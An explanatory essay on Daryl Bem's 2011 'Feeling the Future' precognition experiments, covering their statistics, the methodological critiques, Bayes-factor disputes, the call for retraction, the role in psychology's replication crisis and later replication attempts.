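# Bem's "Feeling the Future" and parapsychology as a control group for science

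## What Bem tested and what he reported

"Feeling the Future" is a 2011 article by the American social psychologist Daryl Bem, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal. It reports nine experiments, with just over 1,000 Cornell University students, in which people seemed to respond to events that had not yet happened. Later tests failed to find the effect, and the affair helped to start psychology's replication crisis, in which many published results did not hold up when other laboratories repeated the work. The case also supports the argument that parapsychology, the experimental study of psychic phenomena (psi), can serve as a control group for the rest of science if psi does not exist. In that case, the field's positive results show how much apparent evidence error alone can produce.

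Psi is the supposed transfer of information or influence by no known physical or biological means. Telepathy is one form of psi, as is precognition, the supposed knowledge of a future event that nobody could infer from anything known now. In *Feeling the Future*, Bem (2011) used "psi" as a descriptive term, without committing to any mechanism, and conceded that no theory yet explained how it could work.

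Bem was an established psychologist. His self-perception theory, which holds that people work out their attitudes partly by observing what they do, was a standard part of the field, and he co-wrote a textbook that generations of students used, according to Roe's *Feeling the Future (Precognition Experiments)*, an encyclopedia article sympathetic to psi research. He was also a trained stage magician. As a young professor he liked to end a semester with a mind-reading show and then tell the class that he had no such powers, according to Engber's *Daryl Bem Proved ESP Is Real* (2017). His view changed after 1983, when the parapsychologist Charles Honorton asked him to look for flaws in a set of telepathy experiments and he could find none.

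The choice of journal mattered because most psychologists did not take psi seriously. Bem cited a 1979 survey of American professors in which 34% of the psychologists called psi impossible, compared with 2% of the other professors. He had presented earlier versions of some of the experiments at parapsychology conferences, where few mainstream colleagues would have seen them. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, where Bem had once been an associate editor, rejected about 85% of submissions. Its editor, Charles Judd, said in *Journal's Paper on ESP Expected to Prompt Outrage* (Carey, 2011) that four trusted reviewers had all found that the paper met the journal's standards, even though nobody could name a mechanism for the results. One of the four, the Stanford psychologist Lee Ross, was a close friend of Bem's who did not believe in psi. He told Engber that the paper had earned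 acceptance by the normal rules of the field.

### The statistics in brief

In most of the experiments, a student picks one of two options on each trial, and a pick that matches the target counts as a hit. The hit rate is the share of picks that are hits. Chance alone gives a hit rate of 50% in the long run, but any real set of picks will land a little above or below that. Researchers therefore compute a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. By convention, psychologists call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

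Bem used one-tailed tests unless he stated otherwise. A one-tailed test counts only outcomes in the direction the researcher predicted. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, the one-tailed p-value is about 0.028, the probability that a fair coin gives 60 or more heads. A researcher who had predicted no direction would also have to count 60 or more tails, giving a two-tailed p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2011) objected that Bem's use of one-tailed tests may overstate the evidence.

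A p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data, so a tiny effect can be highly significant in a large enough sample. The effect size d measures only the size of the effect, in units of the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores from person to person. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small. Earlier psi research had mostly reported values between 0.2 and 0.3. Bem therefore set a minimum of 100 students per experiment, which gives an 80% chance of a significant one-tailed result if the true d is 0.25. All the experiments met this minimum except Experiment 9, which had 50 students.

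### Known effects in reverse order

Bem's central idea was to run accepted psychological effects backwards, with the student responding before the event that would normally cause the response. He told Carey that he meant each experiment to mimic a well-known classic study, "only time-reversed". In every case, a computer randomly chose the later event only after the student had responded, so the student had nothing to infer it from. Roe points out that using established procedures has a rhetorical advantage, because a critic who attacks them also attacks the mainstream research that relies on them.

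In the simplest case, people approach pleasant things and avoid unpleasant ones once they know where they are. In Experiment 2, students saw a neutral picture beside its mirror image and pressed a key to show which they liked better. The computer then picked one of the two at random as the target. If the student had preferred the target, a pleasant picture flashed on the screen, too briefly for conscious perception; otherwise, an unpleasant one did. If students could sense what was coming, they should have preferred the target more than half the time. The students preferred it on 2,790 of 5,400 trials, or 51.7%.

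Priming is the effect of a brief cue on the response that follows it. If the word "beautiful" or "ugly" flashes just before a picture, people judge the picture pleasant or unpleasant more quickly when word and picture agree. In Experiments 3 and 4, the word appeared after the student had pressed the key to judge the picture. The same students also did the ordinary version. In Experiment 3, they responded 23.6 milliseconds faster when word and picture agreed if the word came first, and 15.0 milliseconds faster if it came second, so the supposed backward effect was more than half as large as the ordinary one.

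Habituation means that people react less to something as it is repeated. After several viewings, a frightening picture becomes less frightening and an erotic one less exciting. Bem had students choose which of two matched pictures they liked better. The computer then selected one of the two at random and flashed it several times. If the flashes affected the earlier choice, students should favour the picture that was about to be repeated when both were unpleasant and avoid it when both were erotic. Experiment 5 used unpleasant pairs, with neutral pairs for comparison, and students chose the picture that was later repeated in 53.1% of the unpleasant pairs. Experiment 6 added erotic pairs, and the results for both unpleasant and erotic pairs differed slightly from 50% in the predicted directions.

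Experiment 7 followed up an unexpected result from those two studies. In sessions where the picture flashed ten times, students had tended to avoid the repeated picture even when it was neutral. Bem interpreted this as boredom from the later flashes affecting the students' earlier choice. He tested this idea with pictures that stayed on the screen long enough to see. The hit rate was 49.1%, in the predicted direction but not significant, and he wrote that he wished he had kept to the brief flashes.

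The last effect is that practising words makes them easier to recall. In Experiments 8 and 9, participants practised after the memory test.

### Experiment 1, step by step

The first experiment in the article drew the most attention, though it resembled an old-fashioned guessing test more than a time-reversed version of a classic psychology experiment. One hundred students, 50 women and 50 men, took part for course credit or $5. Each sat alone at a computer, answered two short personality questions, watched a slow-moving photograph of the night sky for three minutes while new-age music played, and then completed 36 trials.

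On each trial, a student saw two curtains side by side. The instructions said that one hid a picture and the other a blank wall, and told the student to click on the curtain that seemed to have the picture behind it. The program actually chose the picture and its position only after the click, then opened the selected curtain. Some of the pictures were erotic, and Bem predicted that students would find those more often than expected by chance. He reasoned on evolutionary grounds that if people can sense the future at all, the ability should serve reproduction and survival.

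Bem reported that the 100 students found the picture on 53.1% of erotic trials (p = 0.01, d = 0.25) and 49.8% of the other trials. The rates for neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures were all close to 50%. The difference between the erotic and the other trials was also significant (p = 0.031).

A reader can check the main figure by hand. Forty sessions had 12 erotic trials each and sixty had 18, which makes 480 + 1,080 = 1,560 guesses. Pure guessing would produce 780 hits on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,560 × ½ × ½), or about 19.7. A hit rate of 53.1% is about 828 hits. The excess of 48 hits is about 2.4 standard deviations, a number called z. Bem reports z = 2.30, which corresponds to about 825 hits. Perhaps 53.1% is the average of the students' individual hit rates, which can differ from the pooled rate because some students made more erotic guesses than others.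 Both values of z are significant on a one-tailed test.

Forty-eight extra hits among 100 students is about half a hit each, which nobody in the room would have noticed. The claim rests entirely on the total across many guesses.

Bem also reported that some people did better than others. The two personality questions, which asked how easily students got bored and whether they enjoyed seeing the same film again, formed a scale of "stimulus seeking". The 42 students who scored above its midpoint found the erotic pictures 57.6% of the time, while the rest performed at chance level. Scores on a stimulus-seeking measure correlated significantly with performance in five of the nine experiments.

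### Practising words after the test

In Experiment 8, 100 students saw 48 common nouns one at a time for three seconds each and tried to picture what each word named. The nouns came from four categories: foods, animals, occupations and clothes. The students then took a surprise test in which they typed every word they could remember. After the test, the computer randomly selected 24 of the words, six from each category, and the students practised these by sorting them by category and typing them out. Bem tested whether the students had remembered more of the 24 words they would later practise than of the other 24.

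Bem scored each student by subtracting the number of unpractised words recalled (C) from the number of practised words recalled (P), multiplying the difference by the total recalled (P + C), and dividing by 576, the highest possible value. The multiplication gives more weight to students who remembered more words. The average score was 2.27%, with p = 0.029 and d = 0.19. Since students recalled 18.4 words on average, that score corresponds to recalling roughly 0.7 more practised words than unpractised ones.

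Another 25 students went through the same procedure without the practice, although the computer still drew up a list of 24 words. Their average score was 0.26%, which is indistinguishable from zero. They remembered 18.4 words on average, the same as the main group, so later practice had not raised total recall. Bem took this to mean that better memory for the practised words came at the expense of the others, as sometimes happens in ordinary memory research.

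Experiment 9 repeated this, but after the test and before the sorting and typing, the students also saw the 24 practice words again, grouped by category, and pictured each one. With 50 students, the average score rose to 4.21% (p = 0.002, d = 0.42), the largest effect in the article.

### The nine results together

| Experiment | Effect reversed | Students | Main result | p | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
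| 1 | Approach to erotic pictures | 100 | 53.1% hits | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Avoidance of negative pictures | 150 | 51.7% hits | 0.009 | 0.20 |
| 3 | Priming | 100 | 15.0 ms faster | 0.007 | 0.26 |
| 4 | Priming, words fitted to pictures | 100 | 16.5 ms faster | 0.014 | 0.23 |
| 5 | Habituation, negative pictures | 100 | 53.1% hits | 0.014 | 0.22 |
| 6 | Habituation, negative pictures | 150 | 51.8% hits | 0.037 | 0.15 |
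| 6 | Habituation, erotic pictures | same 150 | 48.2% (below 50% predicted) | 0.039 | 0.14 |
| 7 | Boredom | 200 | 49.1% (below 50% predicted) | 0.096 | 0.09 |
| 8 | Recall | 100 | score of 2.27% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| 9 | Recall, extra practice | 50 | score of 4.21% | 0.002 | 0.42 |

The sample sizes add up to 1,050. This total excludes the no-practice sessions of Experiments 8 and 9 but includes four students whose priming data Bem discarded because they made too many errors. For Experiments 2, 3, 4 and 7, the p and d values are averages across several versions of the analysis. The mean d is 0.22, and only Experiment 7's result was not statistically significant.

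Together, such results are very hard to attribute to luck. Bem combined all nine into a single p-value of 1.34 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 1 in 75 billion, in a sentence he added to his own copy after the article had gone to press. The p-value measures how unlikely such results would be if only chance were at work. It doesn't indicate whether they came from precognition or from something else, such as a flaw in the procedure or in the choice of data.

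### The safeguards

Bem took most care to rule out poor randomisation. If the targets appeared on the left too often and students also tended to guess left, the hit rate would rise without any psi. He used two kinds of random number generator. A software generator computes each number from the previous one by a fixed formula, so the starting value determines the whole sequence. A hardware generator draws its numbers from a physical process such as electronic noise, and the next number does not exist until the device produces it.

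Bem had a second reason for using both software and hardware random number generators, which makes sense only if one takes psi seriously. A student might use clairvoyance to read the software's already fixed sequence, or influence the hardware by thought. Bem argued that since he found positive results with both kinds, precognition was the only psi explanation that covered them all.

Bem also ran simulated participants to test a more ordinary explanation, that patterns in the random number generator's output had produced the hits. In three trial runs of Experiment 1, each with 100 sessions of 36 trials, a random number generator supplied both the guesses and the targets, so any pattern in its output would affect both and increase the number of matches. The hit rates were 49.5%, 50.4% and 49.5%. In Experiment 2, he also compared each student's choices with the targets from the other 149 sessions,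 to see how many matches that student's habits would produce anyway. After this correction, the hit rate was still 51.7%. These checks make a faulty generator an unlikely explanation, and most later criticism concerned how Bem had collected and analysed the data.

Bem also tried to limit people's role in the procedure. Student assistants greeted the participants and explained the study afterwards, while the computer gave the instructions and recorded the answers. He used several assistants in each experiment and trained them only informally, because he thought a procedure that worked under these conditions would also work in other laboratories. He rarely came in, and according to Engber he left the assistants an envelope of cash to pay the participants.

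Bem offered the software and materials to anyone who wanted to repeat the experiments. He told Carey that he had received hundreds of requests by January 2011. He expected the priming and recall experiments to be the easiest to reproduce and those with erotic or negative pictures to be harder, because other populations might react differently to such images. Other researchers later ran large tests of both recall experiments and of Experiment 1.

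## How results like Bem's can arise without precognition

Flexible analysis means choosing hypotheses, measures, subgroups or stopping points after seeing the data. The usual significance threshold of 0.05 limits false positives to 5% only if the researcher runs a single test planned in advance. If there is no effect and someone runs k independent tests, the probability that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 23% for five tests and 40% for ten. Even an honest researcher who looks through the data, notices a pattern and tests only that pattern has almost as many chances of a false positive as one who runs every test.

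Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn used simulations in "False-Positive Psychology" (2011) to measure how much questionable research practices raise the false-positive rate. One practice could raise it from 5% to 12.6%, and four together raised it to 60.7%. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack cites these figures in *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article*, a 2018 post on his blog, Replication Index, about how Bem might have obtained his results.

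### Choices in Bem's experiments

Experiment 1 pooled two kinds of session. Forty mixed erotic, negative and neutral pictures. The other sixty mixed erotic pictures with pleasant ones, some of them romantic, and used different randomising methods. Bem named the erotic pictures as his main test, and participants scored above chance only on those. In *Why psychologists must change the way they analyze their data*, Wagenmakers and his co-authors suspected that if participants had scored high on the pleasant pictures instead, or low on the negative ones, Bem might have built a different story around those results. They argued that the p-value therefore needed a correction.

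Something like this seems to have happened in Experiment 5, the first that Bem ran. His 2011 article describes a test of unpleasant picture pairs, with neutral pairs as controls. A commenter on Replication Index compared the data with a conference paper that Bem gave in 2003 and found that the first 50 sessions matched an experiment reported there, with the same numbers of women (34) and men (16) and the same hit rate (55.8%). In 2003, Bem wrote that this experiment used six kinds of picture to see whether any would produce a psi effect. Only the unpleasant, arousing kind did, and he then treated the other five as controls. With six independent tests and no real effect, at least one would be significant 26% of the time. Schimmack calculated a p-value of 0.069 for the next 50 students.

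Researchers can also choose when to stop collecting data. If a researcher checks the results as they come in and stops once they are significant, every check is another chance for a false positive. In Experiment 2, Bem changed the procedure after 100 sessions so that the negative pictures students had avoided most often came first, and then ran 50 more. He reported the change and pooled all 150 sessions because the two parts did not differ significantly. Experiment 9 stopped at 50 students, half of Bem's own minimum. He told Schimmack that the semester had ended. Schimmack calculated that the smaller sample cut the experiment's power, its probability of detecting an effect of the expected size, from 80% to 54%.

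In *My email correspondence with Daryl J. Bem about the data*, Schimmack also established that Experiment 6 combined runs of 91, 19 and 40 sessions. Bem explained that students had found the erotic pictures too mild, so he brought in stronger ones after session 91. Bem's article mentions the stronger pictures but presents the 150 sessions as a single study.

Experiment 7, the boredom study, followed up an unexpected result. Neutral pictures that flashed ten times had a hit rate of 46.8% (two-tailed p = 0.04). The rate stayed at chance when they flashed four, six or eight times, and one significant result in four tests is weak evidence. Bem rightly tested the idea on new students. The full sample showed no significant effect, but he pointed out that the 96 students high in stimulus seeking, for whom he had predicted an effect, scored significantly below 50%.

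Bem himself reported many of these choices. In a section called "The File Drawer", he acknowledged extensive pilot testing, listed personality measures that did not predict psi, and described a small habituation experiment with visible flashes that gave only chance results. He also cited a Swedish pilot study that did not find the recall effect. For the priming experiments, he published four versions of the analysis to show that the result did not depend on any single one.

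It is unclear how complete these disclosures were, because Bem has given two accounts of what he discarded that are hard to reconcile. In the 2017 interview with Engber, which Replication Index quotes, he said that if an experiment "just wasn't going anywhere", he would abandon it and restart it with changes, and that he had not kept close track of what he discarded. In a January 2018 email to Schimmack, he denied discarding any failed experiments and said he had dropped only early versions of instructions, pictures and timings, after trying them mainly on himself and his assistants.

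Bem's one-tailed tests also made significance easier to reach. When the p-values in his summary table are doubled to make them two-tailed, six of the nine experiments stay below 0.05. Experiments 7 and 8 miss the threshold, as do both separate results of Experiment 6, although that experiment's combined score (the negative hit rate minus the erotic one) still passes at 0.018. One-tailed tests were defensible because Bem had predicted the directions, and six successes out of nine is still far more than chance would produce, but several of his results were only just significant.

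### The dispute over Bayes factors

Wagenmakers and colleagues thought that Bem had presented partly exploratory results as confirmation, and that psychologists commonly do this. They quoted a chapter in which he advised researchers to examine their data from every angle and to "go on a fishing expedition for something—anything—interesting". They accepted exploration as long as the researcher labels it as such and then tests the resulting hypothesis on new data.

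They also warned against a common misreading of p-values. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that there is a 1% chance that precognition does not exist. That probability also depends on how plausible precognition was before the experiment. Bayes' rule combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. As an illustration, Wagenmakers and his co-authors gave precognition a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰. A flawless experiment with results 19 times more probable with precognition than without it would raise this to about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is still close to zero.

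One of their reasons for such a low prior was that casinos make money. Suppose a gambler could predict the colour at roulette as often as Bem's students found the erotic pictures, 53.1% of the time. Because the house wins on zero, the gambler would win about 51.7% of bets. Starting with €100 and betting €10 each time, the gambler would have a 48.6% chance of reaching €1 million before going broke. If psi exists, either it does not work in casinos or it is too weak to overcome the house's advantage.

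Their last objection was that a p-value measures only how poorly the data fit the hypothesis of no effect, and the data may fit the alternative almost as poorly. They therefore calculated Bayes factors for ten tests from the nine experiments, calling the evidence "substantial" above 3 and "anecdotal" below it. Only Experiment 9 gave substantial evidence for precognition. Three tests gave substantial evidence against it (Experiment 7 and both results of Experiment 6), and the other six gave anecdotal evidence. In Experiment 1, where Bem had reported p = 0.01, the data were only about 1.6 times as probable under precognition as under chance.

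But to calculate a Bayes factor, one has to state how large the effect might be if it exists. Wagenmakers and his co-authors used a standard default, the Cauchy distribution. In *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, Bem, Utts and Johnson objected that this prior put a 57% probability on effects of 0.8 or more, and 6% on effects above 10. No reasonable observer expected effects that large from a psi experiment. Giving so much probability to large effects leaves little for small ones, so when an experiment finds a small effect, the hypothesis of no effect looks better by comparison.

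The statisticians Jessica Utts and Wesley Johnson worked with Bem on an alternative prior based on the effects that psychologists and psi researchers usually report. It was a normal distribution centred on zero, with a 90% probability that the effect lay between −0.5 and 0.5. The table shows the results from Bem and colleagues under both priors. Values above 1 favour precognition.

| Experiment | Two-tailed p | Bayes factor, default prior | Bayes factor, small-effect prior |
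|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 1.64 | 4.94 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 1.05 | 3.45 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 1.82 | 5.35 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.58 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.88 | 2.74 |
| 6 (combined score) | 0.018 | 1.10 | 3.78 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.058 | 0.47 | 1.62 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 5.88 | 10.12 |
| All nine | 2.68 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.632 | 13,669 |

The combined figures differ so much because Bem and his co-authors multiplied the nine separate Bayes factors. Multiplying them treats the effect size as a new unknown in each experiment, so the wide prior is penalized nine times.

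Schimmack, who rejects Bem's findings, also thinks the default prior was a poor choice. In Replication Index's *Wagenmakers’ Default Prior is Inconsistent with the Observed Results in Psychologial Research* (2016), he pointed out that it gives a 50% probability to effects larger than one standard deviation, and argued that results in psychology do not fit this. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers and his co-authors wrote a rebuttal that they never submitted to a journal but later posted online. They maintained that their conclusion held under a range of priors. Bem, Utts and Johnson had already replied that the range included only wide priors, and that a narrower Cauchy prior gave a combined Bayes factor of 1,964.

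The reply has the better argument about the choice of prior, because a test for precognition should look for effects of a size that someone might plausibly expect. But someone who initially put the probability of precognition at 10⁻²⁰ would still be almost certain that it does not exist, even after a Bayes factor of 13,669. Both calculations also take the reported data at face value. If Bem continued the experiments that began well and dropped the others, the Bayes factors exaggerate the evidence just as the p-values do.

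### Too many significant results

Another test is whether such a run of successes is plausible even if the effect is real. Small studies often miss real effects, so an honest series of them should contain some failures. Researchers can estimate the power of each study and calculate how probable the reported number of successes was. Gregory Francis and Schimmack each applied this kind of test to Bem's article in 2012 and found more significant results than expected from the experiments' power. Schimmack recalled on Replication Index (2018) that Bem reviewed his paper and asked for a different name for its statistical index.

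A rough calculation starts with the average effect in Bem's ten main tests, which is about d = 0.19 when weighted by sample size. If that is the true effect, a one-tailed test has about 37% power with 50 students, 60% with 100, 75% with 150 and 85% with 200. Adding up the power of the ten tests gives 6.4 expected significant results, and Bem reported nine. If the tests are independent, nine or more would occur about 7% of the time. Researchers who use this method usually treat anything below 10% as suspicious, so 7% is a warning sign, though not proof. The method cannot show what went unreported or whether the true effect is zero.

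The raw data provide stronger evidence. Bem sent Schimmack his files in 2015, and Replication Index gives separate p-values for the first 50 participants in each experiment and the next 50. Eight of the ten tests were significant for the first 50. Experiment 9 stopped at 50 participants, and none of the other nine tests was significant for the next 50. With a steady effect of d = 0.22, each group of 50 would have about 45% power, so the probability of all nine tests missing significance would be about 0.5%.

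Schimmack proposes that Bem began many small runs, abandoned the unpromising ones and kept adding participants to those that had started well. The final samples would then include the lucky starts, diluted by later participants. He estimated that this would take about 3,900 participants, although his figures add up to about 2,900. A commenter objected that most lucky starts would lose their significance after 90 more participants were added, and estimated that Bem would have needed about 13,300 participants even with a lenient rule for continuing. Schimmack replied that Bem had assembled many of the samples from smaller ones and could have used some other rule.

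Flexible analysis may explain some of Bem's significant results. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn found that four such practices combined produced a false-positive rate of 60.7%. At that rate, a researcher studying a nonexistent effect would get significant results in at least eight of nine experiments about 8% of the time. Schimmack doubts that Bem's simple designs left room for so much flexibility. In emails to Schimmack, Bem offered a different explanation for the decline: assistants start out enthusiastic and then get bored, and their mood affects the participants. The data fit selection better than a steady effect, but nobody has reconstructed exactly what Bem did.

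### The call for retraction

In January 2018, Schimmack formally asked the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* to retract the article. He argued on Replication Index that researchers still cited it as evidence for precognition and planned studies around its inflated effect sizes. He wrote that retraction would warn them and that historians could still read the article.

The main argument against retraction is that journals normally reserve it for untrustworthy data, such as fabricated data, whereas Bem's critics were accusing him of selective reporting. Schimmack himself cited an estimate by Francis that retracting every selectively reported article would remove at least 80% of those in the leading journal *Psychological Science*. The commenter who had traced the 2003 data at first opposed retraction because singling out a parapsychology paper would let mainstream psychologists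 avoid seeing themselves as part of the problem. After comparing the two reports of Experiment 5, the commenter thought there might be grounds for it.

Bem let Schimmack share the data but declined to write a commentary on the posts. He said he was "happy to let replications settle the matter" and planned preregistered studies of his own. The journal's editor, Shinobu Kitayama, responded to Schimmack's request, and the journal has not retracted the article.

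### Bem's part in the replication crisis

Much of the criticism behind psychology's replication crisis was older than Bem's paper. Theodore Sterling wrote about selective publication in 1959, Robert Rosenthal described the file-drawer problem in 1979, and Norbert Kerr criticised the practice of inventing hypotheses after seeing the results in 1998. In 2005, John Ioannidis argued that most published research findings are false. Psychology also had a separate scandal in 2011, when the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel admitted inventing data. In the popular version of the story, Bem's paper started the crisis on its own, and Schimmack comes close to this on Replication Index when he writes that the article "triggered a credibility crisis". Bem told Engber that he got more credit for the revolution than he deserved, because "the groundwork was already pre-prepared".

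The direct influence of Bem's paper is clearest in articles about it. Wagenmakers and colleagues concluded that Bem had "played by the implicit rules that guide academic publishing", and that those rules were at fault. LeBel and Peters (2011), in *Fearing the Future of Empirical Psychology*, used the paper as a case study of common weaknesses in psychology, including a preference for loose variations on earlier experiments over close repetitions. Charles Judd, the editor who had accepted Bem's paper, co-wrote a 2012 article that traced the problem to how researchers handle differences between stimuli. Replication Index's *Social Psychologists’ (Non) Response to Bem (2011)* (2020) criticises that article for not mentioning questionable research practices.

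"False-Positive Psychology" came out later in 2011 and made the general case without relying on psi. It used flexible analysis to produce statistically significant evidence that listening to a Beatles song had made students younger. Nelson and Simmons, who co-wrote it, also worked on a large attempt to repeat Bem's recall experiments, published as *Correcting the Past* (Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues, 2012).

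The main remedy for flexible analysis is preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data. Wagenmakers and colleagues had recommended in their comment on Bem that researchers fix the participants, materials and analysis in advance. They suggested that psi researchers also post these decisions online and work with a sceptic. Three years later, the reviewer in the Center for Open Science's *Bem is Back* (2014) offered to join such a collaboration if psi researchers first produced strong evidence in their own preregistered experiment.

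The large replication projects tested psychology research more broadly than Bem's work. The best known, the Reproducibility Project, began in late 2011 and repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals, including the one that later published Bem's article. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the repetitions.

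## Attempts to repeat the experiments, 2011 to 2025

### The recall experiments

Several researchers who wanted to check Bem's results chose to test recall, partly because he had named it as one of the easier effects to reproduce. Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, reported three preregistered repeats of Experiment 9, which had the largest effect in Bem's article. Each psychologist oversaw one repeat at his own British university, with 50 participants, the same number as Bem. They used Bem's program and changed only a few words that might puzzle British students, such as "pantyhose", which became "tights".

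Ritchie and colleagues also corrected a weakness in the scoring. Participants make typing errors in a recall test, so someone has to decide whether "ctt" means "cat". In Bem's procedure, the experimenter who decided was not blind to the practice list, which left room for unconscious bias. Bem replied that the spelling corrections had made very little difference to his scores. Ritchie and colleagues used two raters who did not know which words each participant had practised.

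The average scores were 0.19%, −2.72% and −0.58%, compared with 4.21% in Bem's experiment, and the combined p-value was 0.83. Together, the three repeats had 150 participants and a 99.9% chance of detecting an effect as large as Bem's (d = 0.42). That chance would fall to about 75% if the true effect were d = 0.19, as in Experiment 8.

In *Replication, replication, replication*, Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012) recount that they first submitted these results to the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which had published Bem's paper. The editor, Eliot Smith, declined to send their paper out for review because the journal did not publish replications, successful or not. He also turned away a successful one. He suggested adding something new to the experiment, and they replied that it made more sense to find out first whether the effect existed.

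After other journals had refused the paper, the *British Journal of Psychology* sent it to two reviewers. One favoured publishing it, but the other raised the possibility of an experimenter effect, in which results depend on who runs the study. The editors asked for a fourth experiment, run by believers in psi. The three psychologists thought this unreasonable because Bem had designed the procedure so that the computer did almost everything, and assistants or students had run two of the three repeats. One version of the objection also holds that sceptics use psychic powers to suppress those of the participants, which assumes that psi exists, the claim being tested. The psychologists withdrew the paper, and *PLoS ONE* published it in March 2012.

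Five months later, Bem's journal did publish a much larger failed replication. Galak and colleagues repeated Experiment 8 four times and Experiment 9 three times, with 3,289 participants in all. They set minimum sample sizes in advance and did not look at the data until they had stopped collecting it. The average score across the seven experiments was −0.04%. One experiment gave a significant one-tailed result (p = 0.04), but seven tests would produce at least one such result about 30% of the time if there were no effect.

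Most of these people (2,845) took part online and may not have been paying attention. To check, Galak and colleagues had another 69 online participants practise some of the words before the recall test rather than after it. The average score was 41.76%, and 68 of the 69 recalled more practised words than unpractised ones. Online participants were evidently doing the task, although an effect that large would show up even in a fairly careless group.

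The same article combined all the known repeats of the recall experiments with Bem's originals. The average effect was d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval that just included zero. Galak and colleagues compared the studies by place, software, publication and what the experimenters had expected to find. The only significant difference was between Bem's two experiments, which averaged 0.29, and everyone else's, which averaged 0.02.

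### Ninety experiments combined

Bem and three co-authors assembled a larger collection of studies. Their meta-analysis, published in 2016, statistically combined the results of 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries. Ten were Bem's own, 69 were attempts by others to repeat his work, and 11 tested for precognition in some other way. They measured effect size with Hedges' g, which is almost the same as d.

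| Group | Experiments | Participants | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 90 | 12,406 | 0.09 |
| Replications by others | 69 | 10,082 | 0.06 |
| Exact replications by others | 31 | 2,106 | 0.08 |
| Modified replications by others | 38 | 7,976 | 0.05 |
| Finding erotic or other rewarding pictures | 14 | 863 | 0.14 |
| Recall | 27 | 4,601 | 0.04 |

The Bayes factor for all 90 experiments was 5.1 × 10⁹ in favour of precognition. For the 69 replications by other researchers it was 3,853, far above 100, the conventional threshold for decisive evidence. The average effect size in those replications was less than a third of the 0.22 in Bem's article.

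The meta-analysis circulated as a draft in 2014, with slightly different figures, and critics objected to the label "exact replication". The statistician Andrew Gelman asked in *Study published in 2011, followed by successful replication in 2003 [sic]* how an experiment could exactly repeat one that nobody had published yet. He looked up one of the supposed exact replications, which used pictures of spiders, and found only a related paper. Bem's 2011 article mentioned spiders only when citing the same group's work. Gelman also objected that the authors had criticized the online experiments, which had unfavorable results, and he doubted they would have done so if the results had been favorable. Researchers make choices within each study and when deciding which studies to count, and he argued that enough reasonable-looking choices can multiply to a factor of a billion.

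In *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander picked out the same spider study, which he dated to 2004. He also distrusted the many studies that had not been peer-reviewed. He found seven experiments on the list that were peer-reviewed, exact replications by people other than Bem. Their effect sizes were 0.268, 0.015, −0.219, −0.040, 0.279, 0.292 and −0.399, which looked to him much like chance.

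The unweighted average of those seven is 0.03. But three of them are the British recall experiments with 50 participants each, and in a study of that size chance alone typically puts the effect estimate off by about 0.14. Seven such studies are too few to distinguish an effect of 0.08 from zero. Alexander's recount removes much of the support for the claim of exact replication, but it does not show that the effect is absent.

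Bem and his co-authors explained that he had started the experiments in 2000 and soon began sharing his results and materials, so other people could repeat an experiment years before it appeared in the 2011 article. This accounts for the dates that Gelman's title joked about. It is harder to see how using spider pictures fits the published definition of an exact replication, which required Bem's instructions, software and stimuli.

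They also argued that an exact replication offers many of the safeguards of preregistration, since Bem's package fixes the procedure and the analysis beforehand. This is partly true, but a public protocol does not oblige anyone to report a failed study. Their argument about peer review is stronger. The 35 reviewed replications and the 34 unreviewed ones had the same average effect, 0.06, so the unreviewed studies did not raise the overall average.

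Bem and his co-authors tried to explain the weak recall results by dividing the experiments into "fast-thinking" ones, where people respond at once, and "slow-thinking" ones such as recall, where deliberate strategies might interfere with psi. The average effect size was 0.11 for the fast experiments and 0.03 for the slow ones. They made this division after seeing the data, so it is a hypothesis that new experiments need to test.

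Publication bias, the greater chance that positive results are published, could also have inflated the average effect. The authors ran nine checks for it and for selective analysis, and concluded that eight supported them. By one calculation, it would take 544 missing studies with almost no effect to bring the average down to 0.01. The exception was a test of whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, which also estimates the effect a very large study would find. That estimate was 0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.05. Three other corrections gave estimates between 0.05 and 0.08, so the result depends on which correction is used.

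One of the favourable checks, which uses only the significant p-values, gave an odd estimate of 0.20 for the true effect across the whole collection. With an effect that size, an experiment with 100 participants would reach two-tailed significance about half the time, but only 17 of the 90 experiments had significant results.

### A protocol agreed in advance

By this point, each side could explain away the other's results. Wagenmakers and several colleagues had run a preregistered repeat of Experiment 1 with 100 participants and found no effect. According to the entry on Bem's article in the open-science group FORRT's replication atlas, their data were 6.2 times more probable under chance than under precognition, even with the small-effect prior Bem prefers. Bem objected that their erotic pictures were too mild.

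The Transparent Psi Project tried to deal with such objections before collecting data. In *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) report that 29 experts, including Bem, reviewed the plan for a new test of Experiment 1. Fifteen of the experts believed that Bem's results showed psi, and 14 did not. After two rounds of changes, the panel agreed that the method was sound and secure against questionable research practices. It also approved the wording of the conclusion for each possible outcome.

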